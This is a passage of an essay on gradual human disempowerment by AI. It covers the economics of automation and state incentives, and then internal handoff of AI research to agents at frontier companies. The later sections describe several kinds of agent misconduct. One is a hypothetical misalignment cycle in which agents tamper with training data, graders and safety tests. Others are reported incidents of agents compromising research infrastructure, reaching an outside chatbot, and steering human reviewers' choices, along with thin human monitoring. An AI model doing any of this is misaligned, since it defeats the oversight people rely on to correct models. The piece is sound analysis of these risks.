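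Culture has also depended on people, because a custom that harmed them weakened the group that adopted it. Duvenaud gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose customs didn't last and which he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. Hanson worries that harmful customs have already stopped dying out as they once did. Automation could make this worse, because once machines supply the food and the weapons, a custom that harms people no longer weakens the group. By then, AI systems would also be producing much of the culture.

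### A state that lives on wages

Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods a year. Workers earn $60 billion of this and owners of capital earn $40 billion, and the state taxes both at 30 percent. It collects $30 billion, including $18 billion from wages. If the state neglects its hospitals until a tenth of the workers are too ill to work, it loses $1.8 billion in wage tax, or 6 percent of its revenue. It also loses tax on capital income when the machines those workers operated stand idle.

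Now suppose AI systems do most of the work. Output has tripled to $300 billion, but wages have fallen to $15 billion. At the same tax rate, the state collects $90 billion, of which only $4.5 billion comes from wages. Neglecting the hospitals in the same way now costs it half a percent of its revenue. The state can afford much better hospitals than before, but it has much less financial reason to maintain them.

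The state also needs people to carry out its orders. A clerk can refuse to process an unlawful eviction, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Duvenaud says the hard part of a coup today may be persuading enough commanders and soldiers to go along with it. Whoever has administrator access to a robot army would need to persuade hardly anyone. The country could still hold elections, but a government that ignored the result would no longer risk a general strike, a mutiny or an empty treasury.

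Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil, and political scientists call them rentier states. According to the "resource curse" hypothesis, countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that every industry could become like the oil industry, because anyone with capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers.

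The record of oil states is mixed. Several Gulf monarchies pay generously for their citizens' health care and housing but give them little political say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is. That suggests good institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they are already in place, but Norway isn't a full test, because its government still needs Norwegians to work.

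*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives a bleaker account of why governments share wealth. In its formal model, an elite gives the mass of people only as much as it must to prevent a revolt. Because the threat of revolt comes and goes, people can rely on the elite's promises only if institutions, such as the right to vote, secure them. The paper cites evidence that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution threatened. If automated police made revolt hopeless, such an elite would have no reason to make new concessions, and old ones would last only as long as the institutions securing them.

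### Why earlier generations kept their leverage

When a baker retires and her daughter takes over, the state still has a taxpayer who can go on strike and may have a brother in the army. So the daughter can demand decent treatment for her mother. Each generation has handed its work to people whom the same institutions needed just as much. If a machine takes over the bakery instead, the state collects its taxes from the machine's owner, and both mother and daughter lose their leverage.

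A state that gets only 5 percent of its revenue from taxing wages still has a small reason to look after its workers, so the difference from ordinary generational change is still one of degree. If the test is whether a protection still works, the difference becomes one of kind once human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. That change may not happen in any particular year. Votes, courts and property could still protect people afterwards, though less strongly, and people could add new protections.

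Being needed is also weaker protection than it sounds. Duvenaud says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", but plantation owners needed enslaved workers and treated them atrociously, and many retired and severely disabled people live well in countries that don't need their labour. On a narrower historical point, he thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were best for growth. If he is right, AI would remove the incentive for those freedoms, but habits and laws might last long after the incentive is gone.

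### Living on capital

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people without wages could still live on what they own. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly make more computing power. People could also tax AI wages at more than 50 percent.

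Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and doubts that everyone will lose it. He thinks all humans could lose power even if engineers solve the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Recent economic models mostly support the prediction of concentration. In the past, factory owners who bought more hammers needed more workers to swing them, so extra capital made labour more valuable. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that this stops when machines can swing the hammers too. Labour's share of income then falls to zero, and the families of the most patient investors grow increasingly rich relative to everyone else. For example, if capital earns 10 percent a year, a family that reinvests all its returns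 will have about ten times as much after fifty years as an equally rich family that spends half of its returns. They see almost no way to prevent extreme inequality except a worldwide tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the argument conflates many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Wear alone could make a large difference. If machines earn 15 percent of their value a year but lose 10 percent to wear, their owner can reinvest only 5 percent.

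*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models the moment when AI replaces all human labour. It holds the total amount of labour fixed, so AI only redirects labour income from workers to the owners of AI. A number called lambda sets how AI labour is divided among households. If lambda is 0, every household gets the same amount. If it is 1, each household gets an amount proportional to its wealth, so one with no savings gets none. People who expect lambda to be high therefore have a strong reason to build up wealth before AI arrives. Holding labour fixed isolates the effect on distribution, but it leaves out the gains that poorer people might get from a huge increase in the supply of labour.

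The results also depend on whether AI replaces people or works with them. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) uses an index of economic power to model a shift in which AI at first makes workers more productive, but once it replaces them, power moves to AI's owners at an accelerating rate. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) treats AI as both labour and capital, and finds a milder shift in versions of its model where people and AI collaborate. How long people will have something to add is therefore the main empirical question that both papers leave open.

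Human owners end up at the top in these models, which fits Davidson's forecast, but the models assume that every machine belongs to a person, so they can't show machines becoming rich. Suppose the law allowed AI systems to own property and they began with 1 percent of all capital. If their capital grew by 10 percent a year because they reinvested everything, and people's grew by 5 percent because they spent half their returns, the AI systems would own half of all capital after about a century, without stealing any of it.

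Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead people to grant machines property, since an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. Duvenaud thinks that denying rights forever to the most productive and persuasive beings in society would be very unstable. Both points are plausible. The economy may not push people to grant machines property, but persuasive machines could still win it through politics.

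Human owners could also lose their wealth in more ordinary ways. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new industrial wealth. Ordinary investors may miss out too. When he gave the interview, most people had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, two leading AI companies. Many aristocrats still stayed rich for generations, and they could marry into industrial families or take jobs, but people who lose their capital in an automated economy can't earn it back.

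Property and taxes both depend on the state, so people who live on capital rely more on the state even as it has less reason than before to serve them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues on this basis that governments should pass a tax on the use of AI early, while they still need their citizens. A token is the small unit of text that a language model processes.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work, so manual workers could do relatively well for a while. Duvenaud expects people who come to live on an income from the state to become something like full-time activists, since politics would be their only way to get more. Governments might then try to limit their influence.

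### Advice and resistance

Duvenaud calls loyal AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, because they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them to organise. But he says this might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as happened before the First World War. A government might also allow its citizens only restricted versions of AI that wouldn't help them organise against it.

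Davidson replies that very few people would need to coordinate, because a few dozen people control the handful of countries and companies that lead in AI. If their AI told them truthfully that they were about to lose power, they would have strong reason to make a deal. He adds that gradual problems give people time to understand and respond. This is convincing for presidents and chief executives but much less so for everyone else, because those few dozen people could protect themselves and leave the rest with nothing. Davidson also says his reply could fail if people came to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and those who still wanted the truth became a shrinking minority.

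In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) complains that stories of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise better because many of them are highly skilled. He also expects different political systems to respond differently, and thinks the European Union's social protections may help it cope with the disruption.

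Resistance does make a smooth decline less likely, but it becomes less effective as employers need workers less. Film studios had to negotiate with the screenwriters because they needed scripts. A strike by people whose work has no value would put no pressure on employers. Workers will therefore have the most leverage early on, when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

### Whether machines' gain is people's loss

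AI can gain power without people losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. If one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other person loses. But a researcher who cures cancer can become rich and powerful while her patients also become able to do more. Similarly, if the economy grows a hundredfold, people could have far more than they do now, even if machines control most of it.

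Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, but his categories are also useful for a gradual loss. He separates three ways in which people could lose power:

- *Domination* means that AI systems use illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation.

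If people kept the Earth while machines settled the rest of the galaxy, humanity would have almost no say in most of what happened but could still flourish at home. Kulveit and colleagues make a related distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may live better than before, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Relative disempowerment seems much more likely than absolute disempowerment to result from the loss of human work.

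Bales also argues that AI systems would have little reason to dominate people who were neither useful nor dangerous to them. Domination makes most sense in a "Goldilocks zone", where machines are strong enough to control people but still benefit from their labour or face a threat from their resistance. A fully automated economy might be past that point. But Bales notes that machines that get nothing from people also have one less reason to avoid harming them. The end of human work could therefore reduce the risk of forced labour while increasing the risk of neglect.

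People can lose what they need even if no machine tries to control them. Bales mentions that many systems with modest aims could together use up the resources people depend on, though he sets that possibility aside. Duvenaud describes a similar case in which people live in luxury until the machine economy grows so large that land or energy becomes scarce. He points out that property taxes already push older people out of large houses.

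Suppose the retired baker pays 2 percent of her income in tax on her flat. If her income grows by 3 percent a year but land prices, and the tax with them, grow by 10 percent, the tax would take her whole income after about sixty years. She would be dead by then, but a grandchild who inherited the flat and lived on the same kind of income would have to leave, without anyone having broken the law. Voters could prevent this by exempting homes from the tax, but only if their votes still counted.

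### Losing control without a first step

This case doesn't refute the first-step claim, but it shows that people could lose control even if machines never designed their successors. Human engineers could design every AI system, each only slightly better than the last, and people could still end up with no way to make their governments listen. A rule that kept people in charge of AI design would not prevent this, and neither would gradual progress in capability.

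A gradual loss also gives nobody an obvious moment to refuse. The people who start an intelligence explosion could in principle decide not to let a machine design its successor. In a gradual loss, that decision is spread over millions of employers, customers and officials, each of whom would lose something by holding back. Any one step is easy to reverse at first. A tax office that replaces its clerks can hire them back a year later, but after twenty years there may be nobody left with the training. Duvenaud expects investors to lose interest in educating people once machines offer better returns.

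If people lose influence without meaning to, nobody will have planned for what comes next. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, grants that people could in principle prepare for a future they don't control and try to make it good, but calls their chances especially poor if they lose control by accident.

Slow change could also prepare the way for a fast takeover. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people's ties to the state gradually weaken until much of the military runs without people, and then a coup or something like it follows. By his account, a society could become much easier to seize over decades without any alarming jump in AI.

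## AI companies whose systems help build the next ones

AI companies already use their own systems to build new ones, so the first-step claim can be checked against a real case. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the tools that monitor them, define *handoff* as the transfer of AI research work, review and decisions from people to AI systems inside a company. By their definition, handoff is complete when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work.

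Handoff isn't complete anywhere. Agents do most of the routine work and much of the checking, while people still make the most important decisions.

### Doing the work

Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of newly merged code at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own in mid-August, and 5.7 by November.

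These figures measure activity. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done, and a company can write far more code without finding more good ideas. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The word "intern" fits the evidence fairly well. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI relied on another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

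Anthropic measures its progress on a scale of six *automation levels* from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and put the pieces together. At level 4, "AI leads", agents do most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

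Suppose a researcher wants to know whether cleaner training data would make a model better at chemistry. At level 3, she chooses the experiment, has an agent write the code, reads the results and decides what to try next. At level 4, she asks the question, and the agent designs and runs the experiments. She corrects it when necessary and accepts or rejects its answer.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated more than 90 percent of its AI research work at level 3 or above. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, but none of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5. The 26 percent therefore doesn't mean that Claude made a quarter of the company's decisions. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues interpret the figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but their main text says humans still make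 those decisions. The definition of level 4 fits the main text better.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also make the change over six months look larger than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to that level. On the other hand, a project could already run with very little human help even though the average is only 26 percent. Agents might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in one project out of four. Only the second case would come close to a closed loop, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report each line of research separately.

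The companies report all these figures themselves and have no common standard for how to count. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

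### Checking the work

Pistillo and colleagues say that people review less than 0.01 percent of what agents do inside these two companies. Elsewhere they give a figure for Anthropic alone that is a hundred times smaller. The figures are consistent because the first is an upper limit for both companies.

OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' sessions reached a human reviewer. Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. After AI systems filter and summarise the flags, people read about 50 transcripts, or one in every one to two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

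These figures are shares of activity that reached a dedicated safety review. Engineers also look at agents' work when they use it, and OpenAI's records show that they step in often. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. But an engineer who checks whether a program runs may not notice that it also weakens a safety test, and companies have admitted that teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

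The share of transcripts that people read also reveals little about how many problems they miss. Reading 50 transcripts chosen by good monitors could be enough, whereas reading 50,000 chosen by bad ones might not be. Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a company plants flaws in its agents' work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. For example, if the monitors flag 90 of 100 planted flaws and the reviewers dismiss 30 of those as harmless, 40 get through. American airports already test their screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens. Outside testers have tried this on the companies' AI monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

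They also want companies to report how long it takes to fix a problem. In September, one of OpenAI's agents found a way to reach an outside chatbot during a training run. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. People could still intervene, but an agent can do a lot in that time.

A larger incident might overwhelm the reviewers, but the greater danger is an incident that the filters never pass on to a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people went on reading 50 transcripts a week, the backlog would take years to clear (about two, at that rate). This scenario is not very realistic, because Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times that many flags in an ordinary week and people don't try to read them all. In an emergency, staff would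 probably stop the agents before reading the transcripts.

### How a flaw could reach the next model

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* mainly warns of a *misalignment cycle*, in which a flawed system passes its flaws to a more capable successor. Suppose a company unknowingly uses an agent with the wrong goals to help build its next model. The agent could tamper with the training data or with the systems that score the new model's answers. It could also sabotage the safety tests, so that the company mistakes a flawed successor for a sound one. The company might then use that successor to help build the following model, and each successor would be better at hiding its flaws than the last.

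Errors in a line of machines stay small if something keeps correcting them, but here the flawed systems help do the correcting. Whether people ever catch a flaw depends on how the odds of detection change from one generation to the next. If they have a 20 percent chance of catching it in each generation, it has about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten generations. But if the chance of catching it starts at 20 percent and halves with each generation because the models get better at hiding it, there is about a 65 percent chance that nobody ever does.

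If Salib is right, an agent would have little reason to sabotage a safety test when its successor might have different goals. But a model can also pass on a flaw unintentionally, as when student models picked up their teachers' traits from lists of numbers. The cycle therefore doesn't require models to conspire across generations, though a flaw is less likely to stay the same if they don't.

Parts of the cycle have already happened separately, but the full cycle is still hypothetical. In 2026, AI agents tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems. Standard tests also failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the full cycle could begin without an intelligence explosion, because it needs only a flawed agent with enough access to the next model and too little supervision.

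### Making the decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions into direction-setting (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if they were wrong). Authorisation decisions include whether to start an expensive training run, release a model or relax the company's monitoring of agents.

AI agents have begun to set some of the direction of research. In one Anthropic project they designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the overall direction. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its agents write, and that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions as Claude does more of the research, but it hasn't said which ones.

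A rule that requires human approval can remain in place after people have stopped making the decisions. If the retired baker's name were still on the lease, she might sign whatever her daughter put in front of her. She could refuse, but her daughter would be running the shop. In 86 percent of cases in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people making research choices picked the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. We can't tell from that figure alone how many would have chosen the same option without the agent, but it is high enough that a signature is weak evidence of independent judgement. Companies could test their reviewers by having agents submit deliberately bad proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject.

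Companies also have a strong reason to remove people from the process. If Claude's sessions do spend 80 percent of their time waiting, removing the wait could make each session up to five times as fast. This reason gets stronger as the rest of the work speeds up, because the human steps then cause most of the delay.

### How much faster research has become

The most detailed outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

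METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

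The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at everything else, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, but he accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

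Even if the doubling figure is accurate, it wouldn't show that the process can sustain itself. The pace could still level off if later gains keep shrinking, the problem of diminishing returns that Chalmers and Thorstad raised. Companies are also still adding computing power, even if no faster than before, so nobody has seen how far AI research would go on AI labour alone.

OpenAI gives two reasons to expect limits. The tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and computing power will matter more as other obstacles disappear. An AI researcher quoted by Pistillo and colleagues thinks that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than it does now. METR, however, found no evidence of obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over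 the next twelve months. METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

People also disagree about how much faster workers must become to speed up the whole company. Anthropic had argued that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts Anthropic's requirement at about a fortyfold gain, and guesses that making labour about five times as fast would be enough. By October, Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. If those reports were right, Anthropic's estimate was too cautious, but METR considers the reports very weak evidence.

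Code output doesn't settle the disagreement either. In a discussion of a model by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one reader considers a case where people spend half their time on tasks other than coding. If those tasks strictly limit everything else, even instant coding could at most double useful output. If the amount of code rose much more than that, either the limit isn't strict or people are writing code for ideas they would previously have dropped. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his assumptions.

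Some commentators draw much stronger conclusions from METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that obstacles could appear. More convincingly, he argues that forecasters who had expected a much smaller speed-up this year should now trust their earlier doubts less. AI assistance is probably already speeding up research a good deal, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether the acceleration would continue without more people and chips.

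### Stopping work already under way

After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, then restored it with new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, or reward-based training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Only some of the work then resumed, under stronger controls.

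People at OpenAI were therefore able to stop the development of new models after agents had become part of it. This counts against the first-step claim, at least if the first step is when machines begin to help design their successors.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59 percent over the next week, but other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed. By those figures, total use fell by only about 2 percent. A rule that pauses one model may move the work to another unless it also covers the computing power the pause frees.

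OpenAI intervened again in September, when it stopped the run in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot. But the company kept handing work to agents, and in November it reported 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, almost twice the August figure.

Senior people at both companies want the industry to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company described how AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal while METR was measuring his company's doubled pace. The people in charge can still stop, but the faster AI makes a company's research, the more that company loses by stopping alone.

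### Looking for the first step

It is hard to say when machines began designing their successors at these companies. It might have been when Claude began writing most of Anthropic's code, when it first led a research task, or when OpenAI's agents could first do several days' work. Each step was a small change from the month before, and people could still change direction afterwards. Different agents and people also worked on each model, so there was no single first machine that the people who started the process had to trust with everything they wanted from later ones.

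Defenders of the first-step claim can reply that none of these counts, because people were still involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor autonomously. If only such a system would count, the claim is still untested. OpenAI's target for March 2028 wouldn't test it either, because the automated researcher OpenAI describes would work under human supervision. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading AI companies expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028, which would require them to build such a researcher and then stop supervising it. People could also lose control before then, if they kept approving proposals they could no longer judge.

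Anthropic tried to define some of the important steps in advance, but people disagree about whether it has already taken them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", while the company was telling investors it might pass it soon.
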